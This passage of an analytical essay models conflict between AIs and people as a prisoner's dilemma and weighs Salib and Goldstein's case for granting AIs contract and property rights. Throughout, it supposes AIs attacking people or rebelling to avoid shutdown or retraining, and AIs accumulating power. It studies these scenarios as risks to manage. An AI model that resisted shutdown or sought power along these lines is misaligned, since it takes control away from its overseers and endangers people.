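| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. "Attack" here includes an owner's decision to shut a system down or retrain it.

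Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal promise not to shut AIs down would probably fail, for two reasons. First, it makes AIs better off only by making people worse off, so AIs would expect people to break it. Second, it works only for some payoffs. In one version, an AI gets 1,500 for obeying and people get 3,500, which is enough to keep both from doing something else. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI from rebelling. They would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone, and an AI left alone would attack.

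A non-aggression treaty fails for a simpler reason, which is that no court would be left to hear the complaint if one side broke the treaty and won.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce bargains of that size, and both sides gain from each one. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gains 3 per exchange and so gains 5,001 over 1,667 exchanges, more than it could have got by attacking.

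That total depends on both sides valuing distant gains almost as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But suppose each exchange has a one-in-1,000 chance of being the last. The expected gain from trading for ever is then 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 needed. More exchanges would not solve this, but larger gains from each exchange would, and the gains may well be larger.

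Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, peace isn't assured, because each side still does better to attack if it expects the other to. Let V be the total value of trade and q the chance that the other side will cooperate. Cooperating is the better choice only if

q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

At 5,001, each side would have to be 99.9% sure that the other would cooperate, and at 6,000, more than 50% sure. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains possible, but argue that granting the rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

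The most serious objection is that trade could add to the shift in power that makes deals fail, because an AI that can own property can buy computing power, influence or weapons. Those who propose such rights reply that AIs strong enough to threaten people would have every reason to attack without them, so the rights at worst delay a conflict. They concede that the delay could make the conflict deadlier if an AI used the time to become unbeatable. They would therefore attach duties, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, and would withhold any right to privacy or to make copies. They argue that rights make such duties enforceable, because an AI with property has something to lose.

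I find this persuasive only while people can still collect the fine. A penalty deters an AI that fears the courts, but the commitment problem is about an AI that expects to stop fearing them. Trade similarly protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think this could last long after AIs surpass people at every task, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on lesser jobs. They admit that this protection ends if people need a resource, such as energy, that the AI would rather use itself.

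Other proposals are more radical or have less support. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AIs the autonomy they ask for, along with many of the legal rights of adults, while acknowledging that this looks risky and would probably be very unpopular. Goldstein suggests bringing AIs into democratic institutions, since democracies rarely go to war with each other. Salib and Goldstein make no firm prediction about political rights, which they think may mostly transfer money from one group to another. Goldstein also proposes giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. Limits on a war depend on lines that both sides recognise, such as a coast or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and AIs may have neither land nor civilians.

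Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers agents that verifiably bind themselves before they negotiate. For example, an agent might hand its remaining decisions to a successor with fixed rules, and a server that both sides trust could confirm that it had done so. The server would only have to report commitments, which is much easier than enforcing them. If this arrangement worked, it would address the commitment problem directly. But people would have to be able to tell what an AI had really bound itself to do, and a government has no comparable way to bind its successors.

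A company with a test server is not yet in this position. Salib and Goldstein class today's systems as ones that people can still reliably control, and somebody inside a company normally has authority over every claimant. But a company shifts power towards an agent whenever it gives the agent wider access. An agent that returned servers promptly when it had no choice may behave differently once it has administrator rights. The company should find out before granting those rights, and should keep the means of taking a server back on a machine that the agent can't reach.
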